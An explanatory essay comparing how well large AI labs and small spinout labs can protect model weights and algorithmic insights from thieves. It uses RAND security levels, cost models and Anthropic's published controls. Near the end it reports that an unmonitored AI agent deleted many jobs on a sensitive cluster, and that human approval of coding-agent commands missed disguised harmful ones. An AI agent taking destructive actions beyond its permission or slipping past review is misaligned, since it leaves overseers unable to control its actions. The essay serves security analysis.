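# Whether large AI labs can protect their secrets better than small spinout labs

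## The two kinds of AI lab and what a thief would want from them

AI labs design and train artificial intelligence models. The leading ones spend billions of dollars a year on this, and outsiders would like to get the finished models and the know-how behind them without paying. Criminals could sell either, a rival company could use them to skip years of research, and a government could use them to close a gap with another country. Labs therefore need locks, guards and background checks as well as digital protections, but they differ enormously in how much money and attention they can give to security.

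Incumbent labs are the large, established developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Spinout labs, which the press also calls "neolabs", are small AI research companies whose founders left an incumbent. A spinout can become an incumbent, as Anthropic did after a group of OpenAI staff left to found it in 2021.

### How big the labs are

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $3.2 billion on staff and $8.9 billion on computing. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had raised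 $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, but had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. The listing on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Tetley (2026). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Deutscher (2026) covered another reported round in November in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Google DeepMind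 is a division of Alphabet and draws on its parent's budget, so it doesn't raise its own funding rounds.

Discovery Loop is a good recent example of a spinout. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies its founders as four former Google AI leaders: Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. They started the company in August 2026 to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that the company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, the first big sum a startup takes from investors. Alphabet, which the founders had just left, was one of the investors. By Dean's account, the team organised its work around its own version control, file storage and scheduling systems within days of launching. It has since run more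 than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure.

Earlier spinouts were much the same. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, before releasing a product.

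A well-funded spinout can have as much money per employee as an incumbent. Anthropic had about 123 times as many staff as Discovery Loop and, before its listing, about 109 times as much money. That is roughly $25 million per employee at Anthropic and $28 million at Discovery Loop. The listing raised Anthropic's figure to about $40 million, and computing bills will use up much of the money at both companies. The spinout still has far less money in total, which matters a great deal if some kinds of protection cost the same for 43 people as for 5,300.

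### Model weights and algorithmic insights

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. For the largest models, the list fills terabytes of storage. It is also the most expensive file the company owns. A 2024 study on protecting weights by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old.

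Whoever copies the file skips all of that. The thief still needs computers to run the model, but RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how the calculations that use the numbers are arranged, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the stolen file.

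Weights are large and sit in one place, which helps the defender. A lab can keep them on a few guarded servers and off everyone's laptop, and RAND's benchmark for quite modest security already requires this. Customers and most staff only need to send the model questions and get answers rather than read the raw file, so the lab can give them an interface that makes copying the weights hard. The size of the file also slows a thief down. Copying two terabytes out over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, which gives the lab time to notice.

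Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, uses the term for improvements in how a lab trains a model, what it does with the model after the main training run, and how it runs the model for users. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea as compact as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

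This makes insights much harder to protect. They are in code on developers' machines, in documents and slides, in chat messages, and in the heads of the people who use them. Many are useful only if they are shared widely inside the company, because the engineers who run the training jobs have to know what they are running. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how important an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

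Stolen weights give a working model at once to anyone with the computers to run it, but only that model. A stolen insight is useless until somebody trains a model with it, but it may then help with every later model too. One example in the RAND paper is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a raw model useful. An outsider who had learned it before publication could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards. By the paper's figures, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, two years of insights are equivalent to an eightfold increase in computing power. That is the most a thief could gain, since much of the progress was public anyway, and a thief without chips, data and skilled engineers would get little of it.

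The money a company loses when a rival copies its work is mainly a matter for the company and its shareholders. The larger worry is how a stolen model might be used. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model. None of these measures constrains someone who has their own copy, and the lab has no way to get that copy back. According to RAND, abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" becomes entirely feasible, so a model that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon would help whoever held the file.

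The public stake in protecting insights is less clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about cheap techniques that get more out of models anyone can download, because a small group could use them without training a large model. But they call it a highly contested question whether the spread of general improvements is good or bad for society, and they leave it open. The safety argument for secrecy seems strongest for the weights of a dangerous model, and weaker for a trick that makes all models ten per cent cheaper.

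### How strong a thief, and how strong a defence

Calling a lab secure means little without saying which attackers it can withstand. RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It pairs these with five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, so a lab at SL3, for example, should be able to withstand OC3 attackers.

| Attacker | Scale of one operation | Example | Matching security level |
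|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely stops such attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | A famous criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3: likely stops them |
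| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | A top-priority operation of one of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

RAND deliberately used weaker wording towards the bottom of the last column. Nobody promises to keep out a leading state that has made one company its priority. Such an operation can have a budget of up to $1 billion, close to everything Discovery Loop has raised. The imbalance is even greater than those figures suggest, because states reuse tools and access they built up over decades, and so pay much less for one more break-in than a newcomer would. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can also each mount more than 100 operations a year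 at OC4, one step down.

An insider, meaning a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks or works under an attacker's pressure, counts as OC3. Insiders have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but they already have access. RAND groups the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five attackers. It supplements the protection for weights. A lab might reasonably aim for SL4 on its weights and only ISL2 on its insights if it thinks thieves want the weights more. The main addition is compartmentalization, which means dividing up secrets so that each person can reach only the part their work needs. At ISL2 this is little more than a habit of sharing secrets selectively. At ISL5 nobody can belong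 to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, researchers face travel restrictions, and staff may have to live on site.

### Two opposed views

One view is that secrets are safest in a few large, rich labs. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service takes shielded rooms, staff vetted to government standards, hardware from suppliers that have been checked, and full-time security engineers. According to the RAND report, the facilities and vetting pipelines for the top level of security can take years to set up and may need the government's help. A company with thousands of staff and more than $100 billion can begin now and spread the cost over its whole business. A company of 43 people would need a security department about the size of its research team, and its investors gave it the money to move fast. Spinouts also put the incumbents' secrets at risk, because their founders spent years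 inside incumbents and remember techniques that the incumbents still guard. Each new company adds another set of laptops, offices and suppliers through which a thief could steal some of the same knowledge, and the thief needs to breach only the least secure company. If a spinout trains a model as capable as the incumbents' models, its weights will be less well protected too.

The opposite view is that large labs are harder to defend because of their size. Incumbents attract more thieves because they have the strongest models and the largest stock of insights. An incumbent has to keep its models online for millions of customers, which limits how far it can isolate them, while a spinout with nothing on sale can cut its weights off from the internet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with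 an insight, and their experts ranked human intelligence (bribery, blackmail, planted job candidates, friendly conversation) as the most worrying threat. Anthropic grew by more than 4,300 people in 21 months, and any one of them could give a thief access. In a company of 43 people, everybody knows everybody, so a colleague who starts asking about work that is not theirs stands out. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. On this view, if institutions like those lose secrets, it is better for few people to know each secret and for no single break-in to reach all of them.

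## Which security costs are fixed and which grow with the size of the lab

The argument for keeping secrets in a few large labs depends on how security costs change as a lab grows. If most of these costs are the same at 43 employees and at 5,300, the large lab spends a small fraction as much per person, but it has no such advantage if they rise in proportion to headcount. RAND organized its security measures by the attackers they are meant to stop, so sorting them by what drives their cost takes some judgement. Most of the measures at levels 3 to 5 fall into four groups.

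| Type of cost | Typical measures | What makes the bill grow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Security leadership and a core team, outside attack testing, shielded rooms, mathematically verified software | A stronger attacker |
| Per head | Background checks, company-managed devices, monitoring of behaviour, searches at the exit | More employees |
| Per compartment | Separate keys, separate assessments, separate suppliers, staff who may not cross | More divisions between secrets |
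| Lost research speed | Approvals, output limits, bans on convenient tools | More research |

### What each kind of cost consists of

The core security team is the clearest fixed cost. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a team of two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger, including at least one person who has faced a capable state's hackers or worked among them. For SL4 it is about 100 people, including at least ten with that experience and some who can find previously unknown software flaws.

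The "whichever is larger" rule makes the SL3 team a fixed cost for small labs and a per-head cost for large ones. Two dozen is 5 per cent of 480, so every lab with fewer than 480 staff has the same minimum. Discovery Loop would need 24 security people on top of its present staff of 43. Anthropic, with 5,300 staff, would need 265, well above the hundred required for SL4. An incumbent that has met the SL3 rule therefore has the headcount for SL4, though not necessarily the right people, while a spinout would have to quadruple its security team.

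The cost of attack testing is mostly fixed too. At SL3 the lab hires an elite outside team, gives it the system's design, the source code and an employee's login, and pays it enough to attempt complicated attacks. At SL4 the testers also need a track record against foreign intelligence services. The lab also has to build layers of defence that should each hold even if all the others fail, with two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The work of designing and testing a layer depends on who is attacking, and hardly at all on how many people the layer protects.

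Securing software is also a fixed cost. At SL4, only applications that have passed a thorough review may run on devices with access to the weights. RAND thinks the popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail because they include so much outside code, so the lab must either put great effort into securing them or write its own. For the most sensitive insights at ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want operating software that has been mathematically proved correct. The work needed for a proof doesn't depend on how many machines run the software.

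The cost of shielded rooms can be fixed or can grow with the lab, depending on how many people have to work in them. A room for a few servers and the handful of people who maintain them costs about the same for any lab. But at ISL5 all work on the protected insights has to happen on secure premises, so the rooms need a desk for everyone who does that work, and the cost grows with their number. Some of the experts behind the insight benchmarks who had a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding is worth buying, while most of those from intelligence thought it essential for protection against states.

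Costs that grow with headcount are easier to identify. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes background checks on all employees, plus extensive screening every six months for anyone who can reach the weights or another sensitive system. To protect insights at the same level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add company-managed laptops instead of personal ones, software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, and random spot checks of workspaces. At ISL4, the lab also approves foreign travel, requires staff with the most sensitive access to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, reviews publications, and searches people as they leave secure areas. Doing all this for 5,000 people takes close to a hundred times as much work as doing it for 50, although a large lab will get some discount on software and become somewhat more efficient with practice.

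Some rules whose cost grows with headcount also require a minimum number of staff. The insight benchmark for ISL4 includes compulsory holidays and job rotation for people with powerful access, so that somebody else takes over the job and notices anything odd. This requires two people who can do each job. If one engineer runs the whole training cluster, as may well happen in a company of 43, the company has to hire a second.

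RAND's suggested caps on how many people may handle model weights don't change with the size of the lab. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights under a limit on output, at most 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Everyone at Discovery Loop would fit under the limit of 100, and nearly half the company could be allowed to copy the weights. At Anthropic, only one employee in 265 could. The same caps therefore narrow access much more at the large lab, and leave far more of its researchers without the access they might want.

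Compartments limit what any one insider can take, but each one adds costs. At ISL3, each needs a codeword, a list of authorised people, a dedicated non-disclosure agreement, training, and monitoring of what passes in and out. At ISL4, each also needs its own encryption keys and independent security assessment. At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments may not share staff, buildings or suppliers. Labs decide for themselves how many compartments to create. Five would divide Anthropic into groups of about a thousand people and Discovery Loop into groups of eight or nine. Under the strictest rules, Discovery Loop's groups would be so separate that they could hardly work as one company.

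In a large lab, the cost of moving information between compartments can rise faster than headcount. If a lab keeps its compartments the same size as it grows, the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples each time its staff doubles, though not every pair needs a channel. Five compartments make 10 possible pairs, and 40 make 780.

The largest cost of security may be the extra work of sharing information between teams, which may never appear in a security budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on it. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel. At ISL3, a member of the other team writes a summary without the secret parts and sends it through a logged channel, which sets off an alert because nobody has made such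 a transfer before. At ISL4, two people must approve the request, and the lab marks her copy so that it can trace a leak. At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and the summary reaches her on removable media under a two-person rule.

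Work on the weights slows down as well. The SL3 rules bar researchers from reading weights freely, and much of the existing software for debugging models or studying their internals needs that access. One of RAND's alternatives is to let each researcher run any code on a guarded server but take out no more than a gigabyte of results a month. Fifty researchers conspiring under that quota would need 20 months to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. But honest researchers would also have to think about how much output each experiment produces.

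ISL4 bars developers who work with sensitive insights from using AI coding assistants that send data to an outside company, which is especially awkward for spinouts. An incumbent can run its own model internally, but a spinout that has not yet trained a strong model would have to host an open one or work without an assistant.

The time lost to security rules generally grows with the amount of research, so a large lab doesn't lose a smaller share of its time than a small one. If the rules wasted 5 per cent of everyone's time (an invented figure), Anthropic would lose about $320 million a year at its recent rate of spending on staff, and a 43-person lab would lose the work of about two people. The experts in the insight study argued about lost speed more than about anything else. They agreed that strong security would be expensive and mostly agreed that it was needed, but they differed over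 whether a particular lab's secrets justified the disruption.

### The measures that take years

The secure buildings for ISL5 need specialist construction and accreditation, and spending more does little to speed these up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any lab that might need ISL3 or higher within the next several years to consider preparing its buildings, staff screening and supplier checks early.

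Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the most urgent of these measures into a draft standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Their first draft, published in March 2026, covers only requirements with long lead times, because they argue that labs must start on these now to have the option of SL5 in 2028.

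Under the standard, any computer with a network path to protected information must be in a "Red Zone". This room has an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio signals, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow a colleague in. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. The design follows the rules for rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Racks that process the protected weights also need their own shielding inside the room.

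Chips take even longer to change. The standard calls for AI chips that block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send to one another, and run only approved code. Designers have to include these features before "tapeout", when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that the makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attack. A lab could avoid waiting for the chipmaker by restricting its chips to a fixed set of checked programs, though this may complicate the engineering.

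Large labs have more influence over their suppliers, and this advantage has little to do with their security budgets. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing are more than 600 times the size of Discovery Loop's entire seed round, so suppliers have a strong reason to listen to it. But once a chipmaker has added a security feature for its biggest customers, smaller ones may be able to buy the same chip.

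Staffing rules also take time to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five tiers of sensitivity and rescreen staff every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Only people in the top tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need two approvals. The researchers leave open whether a private company can ever vet people well enough to stop a leading state's spies, or whether the government would have to help.

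Spinouts have had little visible part in this work. The March draft's provisional list of contributors includes OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but nobody from a spinout lab. However, no lab has a long lead at the highest security level, SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach it yet, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist.

### What the arithmetic implies for small labs

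A simple formula shows how fixed and per-head costs combine:

C = F + v × n

The yearly cost of security is C = F + vn, where F is the fixed part, v is the extra cost per employee and n is the number of employees. In this example, F is $40 million and v is $20,000. Both figures are invented, but they are based on RAND's staffing figures and an assumed cost of $400,000 a year per security employee. At that cost, $40 million pays for RAND's hundred-person SL4 team, and $20,000 per employee pays for a security staff of 5 per cent of headcount, as in its SL3 rule.

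| Employees | Fixed cost | Per-head cost | Total | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $40 million | $1 million | $41 million | $820,000 |
| 500 | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million | $100,000 |
| 5,000 | $40 million | $100 million | $140 million | $28,000 |

The lab of 50 pays about 29 times as much per person as the lab of 5,000. Growing from 50 people to 500 saves $720,000 per person, while growing from 500 to 5,000 saves only another $72,000. On these numbers, a middle-sized lab already gets most of the savings from spreading fixed costs over more people.

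The gap in cost per employee also depends on the attacker. For the SL3 team alone, a lab of 50 would pay for 24 people, or $192,000 per lab employee, while a lab of 5,000 would pay for 250, or $20,000 per lab employee, which is about a tenfold difference. For the SL4 team, under RAND's rule of taking the larger number, the difference is fortyfold.

Staff time can be as scarce as money. Keeping two monitoring seats filled around the clock takes 336 hours a week. That is 8.4 people at 40 hours each, or about ten after allowing for holidays, illness and handovers. Ten people are 23 per cent of a 43-person lab and 0.2 per cent of a lab of 5,000. RAND recommends a qualified team on call day and night from SL2 upwards, but accepts an outside one, so a spinout can rent this service. The two-person rule for Red Zones is harder to outsource. If work inside continues around the clock, the rule also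 takes about ten people, all of them in the top tier of vetting.

The small lab's $41 million a year is 3.4 per cent of a $1.2 billion seed round and about 20 per cent of a $200 million one. The money has to last more than a year, and three years of the same programme would take about 10 per cent of the larger round and more than 60 per cent of the smaller one.

A spinout that has raised $200 million therefore can't realistically afford SL4. It could afford the SL3 team, which would cost $9.6 million a year, just under 5 per cent of the round. Spinouts that have raised $1 billion or more, such as Discovery Loop, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, could pay for either. If one of them says it can't afford serious security, the obstacle is probably something other than money.

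Time may be one constraint on a new lab, since a company founded in August 2026 can't have a shielded building by December, whatever it pays. Staffing may be another. Hiring a hundred security staff would more than triple the size of Discovery Loop, and ten or more of them would need direct experience of state hackers. Incumbents, banks and governments also want to hire people with that experience.

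Finally, small labs may be unwilling to adopt strict security. At SL4, RAND would give the security team a veto over network, product and workplace decisions, and would put preventing leaks ahead of speed. Founders who left a large company to move faster have an obvious reason to refuse. Unwillingness is also the most likely explanation when a lab lacks inexpensive ISL2 measures, such as encrypted disks, a proper exit procedure for people who leave, and sharing research only with those who need it.

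Survey evidence suggests that organisations other than AI labs also often neglect cheap security measures. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more access than necessary and only 22 per cent applied their access rules consistently. Tightening permissions depends more on attention than on money, so a bigger budget alone would not have fixed this.

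### How much a company would choose to spend

A lab that can afford protection may still judge that it isn't worth buying. The standard way to think about this comes from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. A company would lose L dollars if an attack succeeded (L already allows for the chance that nobody attacks). Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability p. If the company spends z dollars on security, the probability falls to S(z, p). The net benefit of spending is

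(p − S(z, p)) × L − z

and the company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

How much a lab should spend on security depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two main families of breach function, S = p/(az + 1)^b and S = p^(az + 1). Here S is the probability of a breach after spending z, p is the probability with no extra spending, and the constants a and b describe how well spending works. For both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss p × L, where L is the loss from a breach.

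The second family shows where the number comes from. Its remaining expected loss is pL × e^(−kz), where k combines a and p into a single measure of how effective spending is. The best z is then ln(kpL)/k. Dividing this by the original expected loss, pL, gives ln(x)/x, where x = kpL. This fraction peaks at 1/e, when x = e. It is smaller when security spending works badly, because the company gets little for its money, and when it works very well, because a small sum is enough.

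The result ties spending to the value at risk, which favours the incumbents. In an invented example, a spinout would lose $50 million if its weights were stolen, and the chance of theft is 30 per cent. Its expected loss is $15 million and its spending ceiling is about $5.5 million, far below the $41 million programme. An incumbent in the same example would lose $10 billion, and the chance of theft is 10 per cent. Its expected loss is $1 billion and its ceiling is $368 million, well above the cost of a $140 million programme. The ceiling for ordinary breaches is much lower. Choi quotes IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024, which gives a ceiling of about $1.8 million even for a company certain to suffer one.

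Fixed costs complicate the rule because in both families every extra dollar adds some protection, whereas half a shielded room adds none. If protection works only once the company has paid the whole of F, and then works completely, the company should pay whenever F is less than the expected loss. That is true even if F is 90 per cent of the expected loss, so the 37 per cent ceiling no longer holds. The small lab must either pay the full $41 million or spend nothing, and with an expected loss of $15 million, it will rationally spend nothing.

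L also includes only the company's own loss, not the harm a stolen model could do to others. If a theft would add $500 million of expected harm to outsiders in the spinout's case, the $41 million programme would be well worth its cost to society, but the company's own calculation would not change. Incumbents leave out this harm too, but the omission matters more for a small lab with a dangerous model, because its private loss may be too small to justify the fixed cost and because a company with $200 million can't lose more than that.

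Choi's own model leads to a different view of size. A company chooses how widely to use AI, written α, and how much to spend on defence, d. The probability of a breach is α/(α + d), so wider use gives attackers more ways in and defence offsets them. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where θ is the capability of the AI and λ measures how severe losses are, given how well the company can contain a break-in. When λθ is greater than 1, the best level of defence is

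d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

and when λθ is 1 or less, the company does best to spend nothing on defending this use of AI. If λθ is 4, each unit of AI calls for one unit of defence and half of all attacks succeed. If it is 9, each unit calls for two units of defence and a third succeed. The probability of a breach comes out as 1/√(λθ), with no α in it.

So the best defence is proportional to the amount of AI in use, and a company ten times larger should spend ten times as much and end up equally safe. The formula has no fixed cost F, so it has no economies of scale. Choi's breach probability is a special case of Gordon and Loeb's first family, in which b equals 1 and an undefended company is certain to suffer a breach. In that case, the ceiling on spending is a quarter of the expected loss. The main difference is that Gordon and Loeb take the company's exposure as given, whereas Choi lets the company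 choose it. In Choi's model, if losses are severe and controls are weak, the best response to more capable AI can be to use less of it. Harm to outsiders makes λ larger for society than for the company, which widens the range of cases in which society would want more caution.

Choi was writing about companies that use AI, and a lab guarding its own weights is a different case. But the proportional model, unlike a plain fixed-cost formula, gives a spinout with few machines and accounts a small α. That should keep the spinout's security bill small against criminals looking for an easy way in, but it helps much less against an intelligence service that has chosen this particular company. The attacker's resources then set the minimum cost of defence, as RAND's flat figure of about 100 people for SL4 implies.

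## What the large labs have built and what outside reviews find

If size improves security, the effect should be visible at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each could easily pay for the hundred-person team that RAND recommends at SL4. At the assumed $400,000 per person, a year of that team would cost less than Anthropic spends on computing in a day. All three companies describe some of their defences publicly. Anthropic gives the most detail, so more of its weaknesses are on record, but that doesn't mean its security is the weakest of the three.

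### Security teams

None of the three appears to publish the size of its security team or what it spends on one. The public information is mostly about whom they have hired or appointed. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a retired general on OpenAI's board, used to head the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking for the American government. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

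The hires suggest that both labs can attract people with the right background, but outsiders can't tell whether either lab has the ten people with experience of state hackers that RAND wants at SL4.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted at the end of August, describes a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, which the security team launched in early April. Anthropic had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", and the effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

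A company of 43 people doesn't have 150 engineers to lend. But these were product engineers, lent for a few months, who also had to work on reliability and privacy. Their help is no substitute for a permanent team of specialists in defending against state hackers.

Google DeepMind can draw on the security staff of its parent company, which was defending search, email and cloud computing long before it had valuable AI models to guard. In 2022 Google paid $5.4 billion for Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. DeepMind is a clear example of the scale argument because Google's other businesses have already paid much of the fixed cost of security.

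### Hardened offices and systems

OpenAI has put turnstiles in its offices, along with "tented spaces" for projects that are closed to everyone who isn't on a list. It also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures stop colleagues and visitors from overhearing things, but they don't stop a bribed employee who has access.

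Anthropic has published more about its computer systems than about its buildings. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on the weights of its stronger models, which together obstruct a thief at most stages of an attack. If a hacker steals an employee's password with a fake login page, the password is useless without the employee's hardware key, a small device that works only with the genuine site. Malware on the employee's laptop should fail to start, because the laptop runs only approved programs. The hacker can't log in from another computer, because the systems that hold the weights accept only devices that Anthropic manages. Those systems also refuse sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even from someone with valid credentials.

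A hacker who gets past all this still has little time, because powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour. Anthropic separates its networks by sensitivity, so a break-in on a minor system shouldn't lead straight to the weights, and a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Other rules stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and a cap on outbound bandwidth slows copying. At a hypothetical cap of 10 megabits per second, copying two terabytes would take about 18 days. Software also searches the logs for unusual activity. During the spring effort, Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

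Outsiders can't easily judge how well these controls work. Anthropic blacked out part of its note on the two-person rule in February. In August it again listed ten controls, with caveats on six, but it removed the caveats from the public version without identifying the six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog. This secrecy is sensible, since the caveats could help a thief.

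Approval by a second person may also become less effective with use. In February, Anthropic described this problem with a different control, which requires employees to approve commands from its coding agent. Their review seemed weak against even simply disguised harmful commands, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and people had grown careless. Monitoring has gaps as well. In August, Anthropic disclosed that an unmonitored AI agent had deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company learned of the agent only through the deletions, and its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on such clusters.

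Google DeepMind has published more about its security targets than about the measures it has taken. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* matches the abilities of its models to RAND's security levels, from SL2 for models that could give serious help with a cyberattack or a weapon up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It recommends each level once a model has the matching ability, so the targets are little evidence of the level the company has reached.

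None of the ten measures on Anthropic's list requires a special building, a new kind of chip or thousands of staff, and cloud providers offer several of them as settings that any customer can switch on. A well-funded spinout could copy most of what the incumbents have described, though it might struggle to keep it all running. Any large advantage from size would have to come from measures that are harder and slower to put in place, and the incumbents have published little evidence that they have these.

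### Vetting, and the insiders whom Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but did not describe the checks. In the filing for its stock market listing, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. A check at hiring does not address later pressure, which is why RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for repeat screening every six months for anyone who can access the weights.

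Anthropic measures itself on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, whose numbers don't line up with RAND's. It adopted the third level in May 2025, as it set out in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), just as it released the model Claude Opus 4. At ASL-3 the company aims to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause. In February it put three groups outside that aim:

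- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider
- about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. In the February report, a sophisticated insider is anyone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules for handling more capable models, defined "basic insider risk" as the risk from people with neither kind of access. Under these definitions, a former intelligence officer working in sales would count as a basic risk, while a careless junior engineer who can request an hour on the weight servers would count as sophisticated.

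RAND gives a disgruntled employee as one example of an OC3 attacker, which a lab at SL3 should be able to stop. ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 because it leaves out the employees best placed to take the model weights. A reviewer could rate Anthropic slightly below SL3 for that reason alone.

Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage, and it sells access to Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The critical post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the promise must also cover espionage teams at those three companies, which run the data centres. Being large doesn't help a lab much with this, since few customers can inspect a cloud provider's staff. A spinout that rents its computers has the same problem, though with fewer cloud providers.

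The August report did not cover sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier AI developer, including itself, currently meets the higher bar of defending against them. It advises the industry to do more than it does itself. In the third version of its policy, it recommended that labs guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive, and it named RAND's SL4 as a reference point, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

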